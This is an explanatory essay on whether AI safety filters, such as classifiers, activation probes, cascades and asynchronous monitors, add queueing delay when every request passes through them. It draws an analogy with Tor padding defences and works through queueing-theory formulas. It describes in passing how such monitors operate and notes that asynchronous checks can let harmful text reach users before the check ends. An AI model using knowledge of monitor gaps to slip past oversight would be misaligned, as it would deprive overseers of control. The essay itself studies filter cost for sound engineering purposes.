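# Whether AI safety filters add queueing delay when every request passes through them

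## Safety filters, shared servers and what "free" can mean

Companies that offer AI language models to the public run safety filters, which are automated checks for harmful content in what users send, in the model's answers, or in the model's internal state while it computes an answer. Suppose a developer tests one filter by itself and it takes 20 milliseconds per request. The company then turns it on for every request. How much longer do users wait?

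A safety filter that takes 20 milliseconds to check a request can add less or more than that to the user's wait. It adds less if it finishes while the model is still working on the answer, because the user would have waited anyway. It adds more if requests queue for the machine that runs the filter, or if the filter takes machine time away from the model. Twenty milliseconds is realistic, since *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 19.43 milliseconds per check, under light load, for a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing AI agents.

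Researchers working on Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit, underestimated delay when they described some defences built on dummy traffic as "zero-delay". *Padding-only Defenses Add Delay in Tor* (Witwer, Holland and Hopper, 2022) found in simulations that such defences do add delay once the whole network uses them.

### Kinds of safety filter

Filters differ in what they examine and when they run, and both affect who waits.

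- An input classifier is a separate model that labels the user's prompt harmful or harmless before the protected model answers. It may be a small model trained for the job, or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. If it blocks a prompt, the protected model never has to do the work of answering.
- An output classifier checks the answer, either whole or in pieces as the model produces it. Microsoft, for instance, runs both prompts and answers on its Azure service through a set of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a variant in use at Anthropic, the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt and so can catch a reply in which "food flavorings" stands for chemical reagents.
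- A probe is a small classifier that works on the protected model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of those numbers and compare it with a threshold. No second language model is involved.
- A cascade puts a cheap filter on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues escalate everything that a probe scores above a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, let the probe settle the clear cases at both ends of its scale and send only the uncertain middle to a language model.
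- A monitor that runs after the answer, or alongside it without holding it back, checks text that the user may already have seen. Microsoft has announced an asynchronous filter of this kind, which lets the answer appear token by token while the check runs separately. Harmful text can then reach the screen before the check has finished.

### How a language model answers, and the words for delay

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and stores the intermediate results for each token in a KV cache in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does the computing. It then generates the answer one token at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, in a phase called decode. Calculation speed limits prefill, while the speed at which data moves in and out of memory limits decode (Mitzenmacher and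 Shahout, 2025, *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*). A GPU rarely processes one request at a time. Under continuous batching, it advances a group of requests together, and requests can join or leave the group after each generated token. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses measured processing times to model how a GPU generates tokens more slowly for the rest of the group while it carries out one request's prefill. A classifier that is itself a language model also requires prefill, on whichever GPU hosts it.

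A post office with one clerk illustrates the terms used to describe delay. The clerk needs two minutes per customer, which is the service time. A customer who waits in line for eight minutes has a queueing delay of eight minutes and a latency of ten, because latency runs from arrival to departure. Throughput is the number of customers the clerk finishes per hour, which cannot exceed 30 at two minutes each. Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of time the clerk is busy, so it is 0.8 if 24 customers arrive per hour. If more than 30 customers an hour keep arriving, the line keeps growing.

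Now suppose that an assistant wraps the customer's parcel while the clerk looks up the postage. The customer can leave when the slower of the two has finished. If the clerk is slower, only the clerk's work is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the customer can leave. The wrapping still takes up the assistant's time.

Timing the post office clerk with one customer and nobody else waiting gives an isolated measurement. It measures the service time accurately but includes no queueing delay. Operators of online services care about both, and usually set a latency target for a high percentile of requests so that a few fast ones cannot offset the slow ones. Pal and colleagues, for example, require 90% of their filter's checks to finish within 100 milliseconds.

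### Four meanings of "free"

Descriptions of safety filters often use terms like "free", "negligible" or "no added latency". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the information from its probes as coming "almost for free". These terms can mean at least four things: few arithmetic operations, little time on an idle machine, no time on the critical path, or no loss of capacity for other users. A filter can meet any of the first three descriptions and still reduce the capacity available to other users.

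Arithmetic is where probes do best. Cunningham and colleagues work through the case of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They give it 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, and a linear probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition for each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the extra computation for the probe is "effectively zero". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses similar reasoning, since the protected model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues likewise count only running the probe as extra computation.

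These statements are right about arithmetic, but an operation count leaves out the time it takes to copy data to wherever the probe runs and the time a server spends waiting for the result. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library for running probes on live traffic, including traffic on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. If an operator configures the library to hold generation until a probe returns its result, the pause on vLLM stalls every request in the batch, including those the probe was not checking. With 30 requests in the batch, a 5-millisecond pause delays all 30 by 5 milliseconds, however few multiplications the probe performed.

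Little time on an idle machine is the sense in which the 20-millisecond filter looks cheap. Take a deliberately simple server that handles one request at a time and spends 200 milliseconds on each. It can complete five requests per second. Put the filter on the same machine and each request takes 220 milliseconds, so the server can complete only about 4.5 per second. Someone who uses the service alone at night waits a tenth longer and will hardly notice. Now let 4.6 requests arrive per second on a busy afternoon. Without the filter the server is 92% busy and keeps up. With it, the work arriving each second would take 1.01 seconds to do, and the queue lengthens until the afternoon rush ends. The isolated measurement of 20 milliseconds was correct in both situations. (Real servers work on many requests at once, so the numbers for a real service would differ.)

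A filter can also add nothing to the critical path. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested filters that work on encrypted prompts, so the server never sees the text in readable form. It ran three filters at the same time as the protected model, on two GPUs, and all three reached their decision before the model had finished its 200-token answer, so they added no latency. But filtering every request still takes up capacity that could serve other users. One of the three filters, an 8-billion-parameter classifier called Llama Guard 3-8B, took up the second GPU when run separately. The alternative was to process the classifier and the protected model together in the same encrypted batch. This needed no extra memory for encrypted data, but a batch that could hold sixteen unguarded requests could hold only eight guarded ones.

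Capacity is the sense of "free" that matters to other users. A filter is free in this sense if the service can complete as many requests per second with it as without it, while meeting the same latency target. Even a slow filter can qualify. If a check takes half a second but runs on hardware that nothing else needs, with plenty of room to spare, it delays only the person whose request it is checking. A filter can also be free in the other three senses and still reduce capacity. Capacity is the only one of the four that a developer can't establish without simulating many simultaneous users.

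### The argument in four premises

The worry about safety filters can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. The filter uses capacity that user requests also need, or it is itself a shared station where requests can queue.
2. That capacity is fixed over the period that matters.
3. The system is full enough for extra work to lengthen waits.
4. The developer measured the published cost without such load.

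If all four hold, the published cost understates the delay that users experience when every request passes through the filter. The size of the gap does not follow from the argument. It could be a fraction of a millisecond or several seconds, depending mostly on how busy the system is. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time from arrival to completion is 2 service times when the server is half busy and 20 when it is 95% busy, according to Mitzenmacher and Shahout's figures.

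Each premise can fail. An operator may give the filter its own hardware with ample capacity, or the filter may use parts of the GPU that would otherwise sit idle. In either case it takes little or no capacity from user requests. The first premise has two halves because separate hardware alone does not rule out queueing delay, since a classifier on its own GPU can still build up a queue.

Capacity may not be fixed either. Operators can add machines, and a filter that blocks harmful prompts early frees the time the model would have spent answering them. But a company that can rent more GPUs within a week cannot necessarily do so within the minute when traffic surges. How full the system is varies with the hour, and services that commit to strict latency targets have a reason to keep some capacity unused.

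Unlike the others, the fourth premise is about the published test, not the server. If it alone fails, users still wait longer, but the published figure already includes the wait. Published tests differ on this point. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor, which checks the model during generation, adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token. The test used 20 harmless prompts in paired runs, with and without the monitor, and kept the generated text identical within each pair. This is a sound way to measure the monitor's own overhead, but it doesn't show what happens when many users compete for the machine. Pal and colleagues instead raised the load on their filter from 5 to 50 requests per second. The median check slowed only from 19 to 25 milliseconds, while the 99th percentile, which the slowest 1% of checks exceed, rose from 77 to 104. Their test loaded the filter's own GPU and did not include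 the agent that the filter protects.

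## Tor padding: a defence called zero-delay that adds delay

Researchers who design privacy defences for Tor usually measure delay without simulating other users' traffic. For a defence that only adds dummy packets, this method always gives a delay of zero, even if the network would slow down once everybody ran the defence.

### Circuits, fingerprinting and two kinds of defence

Tor passes a user's traffic through three volunteer-run computers called relays. The user's software chooses a guard, a middle relay and an exit, which together form a circuit, and encrypts the data in layers. Whoever runs the guard can learn the user's address, and whoever runs the exit can learn which site the user is visiting, but neither can learn both. Many people share each relay. Jansen, Tracey and Goldberg (2021), in *Once is Never Enough*, simulated the full network with 6,489 relays and 792,000 simultaneous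 users, or about 370 users per relay, since each user needs three. When packets reach a relay faster than it can send them on, they queue.

Encryption hides what packets contain, but an eavesdropper can still record when each one passes and in which direction. An internet provider could visit a set of websites over Tor, record the pattern of packets for each visit (a trace), and train a machine-learning model to recognise the sites. It could then apply the model to a customer's traffic, an attack called website fingerprinting. The attack's accuracy has reached 99% in some laboratory settings, though researchers still disagree about how well it works on ordinary browsing.

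A defence can disturb the pattern by sending dummy packets, known as padding, or by delaying real ones. BuFLO, an early design, does both. It sends one packet per fixed time slot on each connection, so a real packet may have to wait for its slot, and it sends a dummy when no real packet is ready. This makes most pages look alike but adds a lot of delay and traffic.

*Zero-delay Lightweight Defenses against Website Fingerprinting* (Gong and Wang, 2020) introduces FRONT, a defence that only adds dummy packets. It sends a random number of them, most in the first few seconds of a page load, because that part of the trace reveals the most about the site. The middle relay discards the dummies, but the guard has to forward them like any other packet, since its operator could be the eavesdropper.

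Tor's developers have tried to avoid defences that hold packets back. Kadianakis, Polyzos and colleagues (2021), in *Tor circuit fingerprinting defenses using adaptive padding*, describe a padding framework that is now part of the Tor software. They expected bandwidth to keep getting cheaper, and did not consider it Tor's scarcest resource. Tor's capacity did grow from about 100 to about 400 gigabits per second in five years, according to Jansen and colleagues, but such gradual growth would not help if every user switched on a defence on the same day.

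### Why the usual tests give padding a delay of zero

The most common test doesn't involve a network at all. Researchers record traces of page loads over Tor, then use a program to edit each trace as the defence would have changed it. Gong and Wang define the resulting delay as

latency overhead = (t′ − t) / t

where t is the time of the last real packet in the original trace and t′ is the time of the same packet after editing.

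If a page's last real packet arrives after 10 seconds and a defence delays it to 12 seconds, the overhead is 20%. If a defence inserts 3,000 dummy packets instead, the program adds 3,000 lines to the file but doesn't change the real packets' timestamps, so the overhead is (10 − 10) / 10 = 0, as it would be for any number of dummies.

Gong and Wang reported extra data separately from time overhead, as a burden on the network, and treated the two as independent to keep the analysis simple. They acknowledged that when bandwidth is a concern, using more of it "will likely delay page loading but will not change the time overhead". The term "zero-delay" in their paper's title was therefore accurate under their definition, which excluded this kind of delay.

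The other common test runs the defence on a single real connection. Holland, Carpenter and colleagues (2024) tested the padding defence in *DeTorrent* this way on the live Tor network. It adds 98.9% to the traffic of a page load, nearly doubling it. If one user among 792,000 does this, total traffic rises by roughly a millionth, far too little to notice, but if all of them do it, the guards and middle relays have to carry nearly twice as much. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that padding may cause some delay when many people use it.

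*Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues, 2026) points out another limitation of single-connection tests. Researchers often run the defence between the user's computer and a server of their own at the entrance to Tor. The dummies go no further than that server, while the slowest part of the route is probably inside Tor. The server also often has no other users.

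### Simulating a network in which everyone pads

To find out what happens when everyone pads, Witwer and colleagues used Shadow, a simulator that runs the real Tor software on simulated computers. They built small copies of Tor from the network's published statistics for March 2022, two at 0.5% of its size and two at 0.75%. Each copy would have had a few dozen relays and simulated users generating realistic traffic.

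They compared ordinary Tor, as the control, with three padding defences: Random Extend Burst (REB), Spring and Interspace. A search algorithm had helped to design Spring and Interspace. They ran each of the four set-ups 20 times, and in every run 100 test clients repeatedly downloaded files of 50 KiB, 1 MiB and 5 MiB.

Witwer and colleagues also introduced a measure called time-to-nth-byte. Each time data reached a test client, they recorded the time and the total bytes received. They then calculated the median time to reach any point in the download, such as the first quarter or the last byte. This shows whether a defence slows the start of a download or its end, which a single completion time would not. The measure also works for any defence, whether it pads or delays packets, because it records only when content arrives.

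The 1 MiB downloads came closest to the expected results. With Spring, the median time to download the first quarter of the file was 2.7% longer than the control, and with Interspace it was 6.3% longer. For the full download, the differences were 1.6% and 7.8%. Downloads with REB finished slightly sooner than the control.

For the other file sizes, the defences were mostly faster than ordinary Tor, although adding traffic to a network shouldn't make it faster. For 50 KiB files, ordinary Tor was the slowest of the four, and REB finished 5.5% sooner. For 5 MiB files, Interspace added some delay, while REB and Spring were both faster than ordinary Tor, Spring by 9.6%.

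### How failed downloads can hide delay

Failed downloads are most of the explanation. With Spring, 99% of the 5 MiB downloads failed, compared with 25% in the control. With REB, 89% of the 1 MiB downloads failed. Witwer and colleagues suspected errors in Tor's padding code but could not establish exactly how the failures occurred. They left failed downloads out of the timing results, which can make a slow system look fast in two ways.

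The first is that the defence changes which downloads are counted. Suppose five downloads take 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 seconds without a defence, so the median is 4. With a defence, each would take a fifth longer, or 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 7.2 and 12 seconds, but the two slowest fail. The median of the remaining three is 3.6 seconds, so the defence looks 10% faster than no defence, although it slowed every download.

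Failures can also speed up the surviving downloads, because a download that breaks off stops using the relays and leaves more capacity for the rest. Witwer and colleagues think this is why even the 50 KiB downloads sped up, since files of all sizes shared the same simulated network.

Time limits can also hide delay. In the simulations that Jansen and colleagues ran with the same modelling tools, a test download counted as failed if it took longer than 15 seconds for 50 KiB, 60 seconds for 1 MiB or 120 seconds for 5 MiB. If Witwer and colleagues kept those limits, their delay figures would have left out any download that congestion slowed past the limit.

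Witwer and colleagues conclude that the true delay is probably higher than the one they measured. Their main evidence is that, with Spring and Interspace, downloads with more padding were more likely to fail, so the ones that finished and could be timed had relatively little. This and the lighter load give good reason to expect an underestimate.

Some of the measured delay may have nothing to do with queues, though, because the faulty code that made downloads fail may also have slowed some that finished. Downloads with more padding did take longer, but the amount of padding accounted for only 21% of the variation in download time with Interspace and 28% with Spring (R² of 0.21 and 0.28).

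Even the link between padding and slowness is ambiguous, because slowness could cause padding as well as result from it. Tor's padding framework lets a defence insert dummy packets into unusual gaps between packets, and a download that is slow for some other reason may have more such gaps and more time to collect dummies. Getting a figure for the delay without failures would require working code and new runs.

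### Whether the simulated networks were large enough

A small copy of Tor contains a random selection of relays, so it can be slow or fast for reasons unrelated to padding. Jansen and colleagues had studied this problem a year earlier, running 420 Shadow simulations to test the effect of a 20% rise in user traffic on copies of Tor at 1%, 10% and 30% of its size.

In a copy of Tor at 30% of its full size, five runs at each traffic level were enough to show that extra traffic slowed downloads. At 10%, the slowdown was clear after 100 runs at each level. At 1%, even 100 runs at each level were not enough to tell, and the best estimate was that extra traffic made 1 MiB downloads faster. Jansen and colleagues recommend copies of at least 10% and strongly advise against 1%. Witwer and colleagues used copies smaller than that.

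Their 20 runs per set-up also provide less evidence than runs on 20 different networks would, because they came from only four. Jansen and colleagues found that results varied much more between networks than between repeated runs on one network. Witwer and colleagues probably used the same four networks for every set-up, which would cancel out some of this variation in the comparison. But they give no confidence intervals, and a difference of 1.6%, or even 7.8%, could be due to chance.

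The larger simulations support the general claim with far better statistics, showing that when everyone shares a network of fixed capacity, 20% more traffic makes downloads slower and more likely to fail. Padding also adds traffic, but the comparison isn't exact, because new users load all three relays on a circuit while padding stops at the middle one. If exits were the main bottleneck, padding would do less harm than the same amount of ordinary traffic. Still, it would be surprising if a defence that adds 50% more traffic had no effect on a busy guard.

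### Putting a speed limit on one connection

Pulls and colleagues returned to editing recorded traces, but gave each connection a maximum speed. They set the limit for each defended trace to the highest number of packets per second, in either direction, in the original recording. When real and dummy packets together exceed the limit, the simulator delays the traffic that follows. At a limit of 500 packets per second, each overloaded millisecond adds 2 milliseconds, so a burst that overloads 1,000 separate milliseconds delays the rest of the page by 2 seconds.

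They tested FRONT, Interspace and two other padding defences. Break-Pad sends much of its padding in bursts near the start, and the team's own ephemeral padding gives each connection its own randomly generated rules. All four had a delay overhead of exactly 0% without a speed limit, as in any trace-editing test, but added delay once the limit was applied.

| Defence | Extra traffic, BigEnough | Added delay, BigEnough | Extra traffic, Gong-Surakav | Added delay, Gong-Surakav |
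|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-Pad | 75.3% | 332.6% | 46.2% | 18.9% |
| FRONT | 18.2% | 111.2% | 10.8% | 3.0% |
| Ephemeral padding | 64.3% | 43.9% | 53.7% | 2.1% |
| Interspace | 56.3% | 17.9% | 52.2% | 0.6% |

BigEnough and Gong-Surakav are two collections of recorded page loads. All the figures in the table are with the speed limit applied. The average page in BigEnough took 28.1 seconds to load without a defence. For a page like that, Break-Pad's 332.6% would add about a minute and a half.

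The delay here depends more on when the padding arrives than on how much there is. On BigEnough, FRONT added less than a third as much traffic as Interspace but about six times as much delay. FRONT concentrates its dummies near the start of the page load, where together they can exceed the limit. Without tuning, its delay would probably have been longer, because Pulls and colleagues chose the settings that gave the least delay of those they tried.

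They also tested three defences that deliberately hold packets back. With the speed limit, these added between 124% and 147% delay on BigEnough, less than half as much as Break-Pad. So a defence that never deliberately delays packets can delay the page more than one that does. Witwer and colleagues had warned of this, and argued that researchers should stop favouring padding merely because it scores zero for delay in the usual tests. But the ranking depends on the data. On Gong-Surakav, Break-Pad added less delay than any of the three.

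The gap between the two collections is the main reason not to treat any single percentage as the delay that padding adds. Pulls and colleagues tuned the defences for BigEnough and applied them unchanged to Gong-Surakav, yet the delays there were far smaller. For FRONT and ephemeral padding, the variation between test rounds was larger than the average delay. The researchers don't fully explain the gap between the collections. BigEnough records time only in 10-millisecond steps, which may contribute because it could distort a simulation that checks for overload every millisecond.

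Pulls and colleagues say that their model may overestimate delay. It places the bottleneck on the stretch of the route that carries the padding, which they call the worst case. Its speed limit is also probably too low, because it is based on the fastest moment in a recording, and the connection may have been able to go faster. But the model underestimates the effect of large bursts, because it adds delay only once per millisecond, no matter how many packets are over the limit.

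The model also contains only one user, so it shows a user's padding delaying their own traffic, as when someone's backup slows down their own video call. It does not show one person's padding delaying somebody else, which is the effect that Witwer and colleagues set out to find. Both studies show that padding adds delay when capacity is limited, but they measure different kinds of delay, so Interspace's 7.8% in one and 17.9% in the other are not two estimates of the same number. The teams are also not entirely separate, since Ethan Witwer is an author of both papers.

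When Pulls and colleagues published, Mullvad, a company that sells a virtual private network (VPN), had offered ephemeral defences as an option for about a year, and thousands of people were using them daily. Pulls and colleagues take the growing number of users as a sign that the service remains acceptably fast. This is some evidence that users can tolerate padding in practice, but those who find it too slow can turn it off, and VPN servers typically have excellent bandwidth.

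### The gap in the evidence since 2022

No later simulation of padding across a whole Tor network appears to have been published. The simulator isn't the obstacle, since *Once is Never Enough* had already shown that Shadow can simulate Tor at full size on a machine with about 4 terabytes of memory. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) used a copy at 10% of Tor's size, with 719 relays and 75,234 clients, to test a new way of choosing guards.

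A proper test of padding would also be feasible. In a network 10% of Tor's size, Jansen and colleagues needed about 19 hours per run with normal traffic and 23 hours with 20% more traffic. They recommend at least ten runs with a defence and ten without. At those speeds, the twenty runs would take less than three weeks on one large machine, though heavy padding would slow them.

The old description is still in use. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) describes FRONT's dummies as having "zero latency cost", and *Local Order Matters* (2026) calls another padding defence, BRO, "zero-delay". Both are correct if delay is defined as in Gong and Wang's formula, but a reader deciding whether a million people should switch on the defence could easily take it to mean something else.

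### What carries over to other shared systems

Padding slows Tor down because it adds work to everyone's traffic, and relays have a fixed capacity at any given moment. Both conditions can also hold for a safety filter that shares machines with the model it protects.

Turning on a safety filter for one test account while everyone else's requests go unfiltered is like testing a padding defence on a single Tor connection. Failed requests can also distort a load test of an AI service, as they did in the Tor simulations. If an overloaded server rejects requests or lets them time out, a median that covers only completed requests leaves out the worst delays. Reporting the failure rate alongside the delay makes this omission visible.

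The size of the delay in Tor does not apply to AI safety filters. DeTorrent nearly doubles a user's traffic, and even Interspace increases it by more than half, while a simple probe adds a far smaller share to a language model's computation. A separate classifier needs more compute than a probe but can run on its own machines, whereas padding has to use the same relays as the traffic it protects.

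Tor also depends on volunteers for its relays and, unlike an AI company, cannot order more hardware when traffic rises.

A guard also cannot send dummies to the back of the queue, because the defence works only if nobody at the guard can tell them from real packets. An AI company, by contrast, knows which work belongs to the filter and can let users' requests go first. This helps when the filter checks answers after users have received them, but if the answer has to wait for the filter, putting the filter last delays the answer too.

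## How waiting time grows as a server fills up

The server in the earlier example spends 200 milliseconds on each request. If four requests arrive per second, it is busy 80% of the time. Under standard assumptions, the average user waits 800 milliseconds behind other people's requests and gets an answer after 1 second. Adding a 20-millisecond filter on the same server raises that average to 1.83 seconds, an increase of 833 milliseconds.

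The server isn't overloaded in this example. With the filter on, it is busy 88% of the time and keeps up with demand indefinitely.

### One server and one queue

The figures come from M/M/1, the simplest model in queueing theory. It has one server, which handles one request at a time in order of arrival, and a queue of unlimited length. Requests arrive at random, at a constant average rate. Service times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long. With this distribution, a request that has been in service for a while needs, on average, as much further time as one that has just begun. The two Ms mean that arrivals and service are both memoryless in this way, and the 1 means that there is one server.

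If S is the average service time and λ is the average number of arrivals per second, utilisation is ρ = λS. In the example without the filter, ρ = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The average time from arrival to answer, T, follows from two facts. A new request finds N others in the system on average, including the one in service. Each of them takes S on average, and then the new request takes S itself, so

T = (N + 1) × S.

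The other fact is Little's law, N = λT. If four requests arrive per second and each stays for 1 second, four are present on average. Putting this into the first equation gives T = S + ρT, and therefore

T = S / (1 − ρ).

At 90% utilisation, the average request takes ten times the average service time to complete, including waiting. At 99%, it takes a hundred times as long. *Latency Sneaks Up On You* (Brooker, 2021), an engineer's introduction to the subject, gives the same result as a count of requests. The average number in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation, which gives 1 request at 50% utilisation and 99 at 99%.

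The formula also implies that waiting makes up a share ρ of the total time, which allows a rough check against a real system. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed two hours of recorded traffic from AI agents on a small GPU cluster. One set-up tied each agent's session to a single GPU for prefill, so each GPU had its own queue. Waiting made up 24.8% of the time to the first token of the answer in the hour with 29% average utilisation, and 49.4% in the hour with 45%. M/M/1 would predict 29% and 45%. Two measurements can't confirm a formula, and a GPU serving a language model differs from the M/M/1 server in many ways, but the waiting was substantial even with more than half the capacity idle.

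### How much delay a filter adds

Suppose a filter runs on the same server and raises every service time by a fraction ε. The service time becomes S(1 + ε) and utilisation becomes ρ(1 + ε), so T grows by a factor of

(1 + ε)(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ(1 + ε)).

Subtracting 1 and simplifying leaves the percentage increase:

ε / (1 − ρ(1 + ε)).

The denominator is the share of time the server is idle with the filter on. If a filter adds 1% to the work and the server is then idle a tenth of the time, the average time rises by 10%. When ε is small, the idle share hardly changes, so the filter's percentage overhead is multiplied by about 1/(1 − ρ).

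Anthropic has reported overheads of 1% and 23.7% for two generations of its classifiers. The table shows how much overheads like these would increase the average time from arrival to answer if all the extra work fell on one simple server.

| Extra work per request | Server 50% busy before | 80% busy | 90% busy | 95% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2% | +5% | +11% | +25% |
| 5% | +11% | +31% | +91% | 21 times as long |
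| 10% | +22% | +83% | 11 times as long | over capacity |
| 23.7% | +62% | 24 times as long | over capacity | over capacity |

Where the table has "over capacity", the queue keeps growing and there is no average to report.

The added delay grows even faster in milliseconds than as a percentage, because the percentage applies to a total time that is also growing. A 1% filter takes 2 milliseconds on the 200-millisecond server, but it adds about 8 milliseconds to the average time at half load, 52 at 80%, 220 at 90% and 988 at 95%. Zou and colleagues derive the same pattern for waiting time, which rises with utilisation at a rate of S/(1 − ρ)². On a busy server of this kind, the added delay in milliseconds is therefore roughly the filter's time measured in isolation multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ)², while the percentage increase is roughly the isolated percentage multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ).

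Most of the 220 milliseconds comes from a longer queue. At 90% utilisation, nine requests on average are already in the system when a new one arrives. The filter adds 2 milliseconds to each of these ten requests, or 20 milliseconds in total. It also slows the server, which raises the average number already present from nine to almost ten, and processing the extra request takes about 200 milliseconds.

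Utilisation changes during the day, so calculating the delay from the day's average utilisation understates it. Suppose a server is 50% busy for half the day and 90% busy for the other half. Its average utilisation is 70%. At that level, the formula gives a typical time of 3.3 service times, and a filter that adds 1% to the service time raises the typical time by 3.4%. But most requests arrive during the busy half. Averaged over all requests, the time is 7.1 service times and the filter raises it by 10%.

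In the traffic that Zou and colleagues studied, requests arrived faster during some morning surges, between about 6:30 and 8:00, and the average request also needed more work. An agent's next request usually repeats most of the previous one, so the server can reuse stored results. During these surges, more of the requests came from new sessions with nothing to reuse.

### When some requests take much longer than others

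A filter built as a cascade adds a little work to most requests and a lot to a few, and those few also delay the requests queued behind them.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait for any mix of service times, as long as requests arrive at random and a single server takes them in order:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

W is the wait before service starts, and E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. The times are squared because a long request adds delay in two ways. Another request is more likely to arrive while the server is working on it, and that request then waits longer for the server to finish. A request of length s occupies the server for s seconds and has s/2 seconds left, on average, when another arrives, so the delay it adds grows with s².

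Take a server that needs exactly 1 second per request, with 0.8 requests arriving per second. The formula gives

W = 0.8 × 1 / (2 × 0.2) = 2.0 seconds.

The M/M/1 formula would give 4 seconds at the same utilisation, since exponential service times vary and these don't.

Now let a filter pick out 5% of requests for a closer check that occupies the same server for another second. The average service time rises to 1.05 seconds and utilisation to 0.84. The average square is 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 2² = 1.15, so

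W = 0.8 × 1.15 / (2 × 0.16) ≈ 2.9 seconds.

The closer checks add only 0.05 seconds of work per request on average, but everyone waits almost 0.9 seconds longer, including the 95% whose requests don't get one.

In this case the extra load matters more than its unevenness. If the filter added 0.05 seconds to every request instead, the wait would still be 2.8 seconds. Unevenness becomes the larger factor when the checks are rarer and longer. A check that takes five extra seconds on 1% of requests adds the same average work but raises the wait to 3.4 seconds, and one that takes 50 extra seconds on 0.1% raises it to 9 seconds.

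The average wait also depends on which requests get the extra work. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) applies the formula to a model that spends a different number of reasoning tokens on each type of question. The server handles one question at a time, and its service time grows in proportion to the tokens. The paper shows that an extra token for one type of question lengthens the average wait for all types, and lengthens it more if that type already takes long.

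A filter increases the average wait more when it adds time to long requests than when it adds the same time to short ones. Suppose half of all requests take 0.5 seconds and half take 1.5, with 0.8 arriving per second. The average wait is then 2.5 seconds. Adding 0.1 seconds to each short request raises it to 3.3 seconds, while adding 0.1 seconds to each long request raises it to 3.5. An output check that reads the whole answer adds more time to long answers, where the added time increases the wait more.

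### Many servers behind one queue

A fair objection to the table of filter delays above is that it assumes a single server, while large AI services run on many. Servers that share one queue work like a post office with ten clerks and a single line. A customer waits only if all ten clerks are busy, and a complicated parcel occupies only one of them.

The Erlang C formula extends M/M/1 to c identical servers that share one queue. Write a = λS for the amount of work arriving, counted in servers' worth, so that ρ = a/c. The probability that a new request has to wait is

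P = Q / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + Q), where Q = aᶜ / (c!(1 − ρ)),

and the average wait is

W = P × S / (c(1 − ρ)).

With one server, P equals ρ and the formula reduces to the M/M/1 result. With more servers, P falls quickly. Brooker (2020), in *Surprising Economics of Load-Balanced Systems*, calculates that at half load 13% of requests wait with five servers and 3.6% with ten. In Brooker's simulations, the slowest requests improve in much the same way as the average.

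The next table gives the average wait, in service times, for pools of three sizes at the same utilisation per server.

| Utilisation | 1 server | 10 servers | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.6 | 0.88 |

At most load levels, pooling servers removes nearly all the waiting and therefore most of the magnification. In a pool of 100 servers that is 90% busy, a filter that adds 1% more work increases the average time by 1.6%, compared with 11% on a single server. At 95% busy, the increase is 4.9% instead of 25%. In a pool that is 80% busy, a filter that adds 23.7% more work makes requests take 2.3 times as long, compared with 24 times on a single server. But pooling doesn't raise the limit on how much work each server can handle. If the servers are already 90% busy,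 23.7% more work exceeds their capacity, however many there are.

The comparison so far holds utilisation fixed, but operators have no reason to do that. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* explains that the appropriate utilisation typically rises with the number of servers, because a larger pool can be busier and still give the same service. If an operator accepts an average wait of a tenth of a service time, one server can be only 9% busy, ten servers can be 73% busy, and a hundred can be 95% busy. A filter that adds 5% more work per request then raises the average time, including both waiting and service, by 5.5% with one server and by 9% with ten. With a hundred servers, the average time becomes 4.7 times as long, because the filter brings utilisation to 99.75%.

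So a large pool of servers protects users from the queueing delay a filter causes only if the operator leaves spare capacity unused. If the operator has already taken advantage of the pool's size to run the machines fuller, there is little room left for the filter's extra work.

Real clusters also fall short of the ideal pool, since a request can't always go to whichever machine is free. For the agents in Zou and colleagues' study, a session's stored results are on one machine, and sending the next request elsewhere means copying or recomputing them. Zou and colleagues calculate that four perfectly pooled prefill GPUs would have had 2.9% of the waiting of four separate queues in the hour at 29% utilisation, and 7.1% in the hour at 45%. An existing scheduler that moves a session only once its GPU is overloaded left more than a third of the waiting in both hours.

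Zou and colleagues' scheduler chooses a machine anew for every request, weighing the queue there against the time needed to fetch the stored results. In a test on 32 GPUs, it cut the average wait to 64 milliseconds, from 1,464 with the existing scheduler. Both schedulers ran on the same machines with the same recorded requests, so a filter's effect on delay can depend on the routing software as well as on how busy the machines are.

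### When delay produces more requests

Users in the M/M/1 model send requests at the same average rate however long the queue is, as Brooker points out. The magnification so far therefore involves no feedback loop, because the longer queue caused by a filter doesn't lead to more requests. If the operator turns the filter off, the queue shrinks back to its old length.

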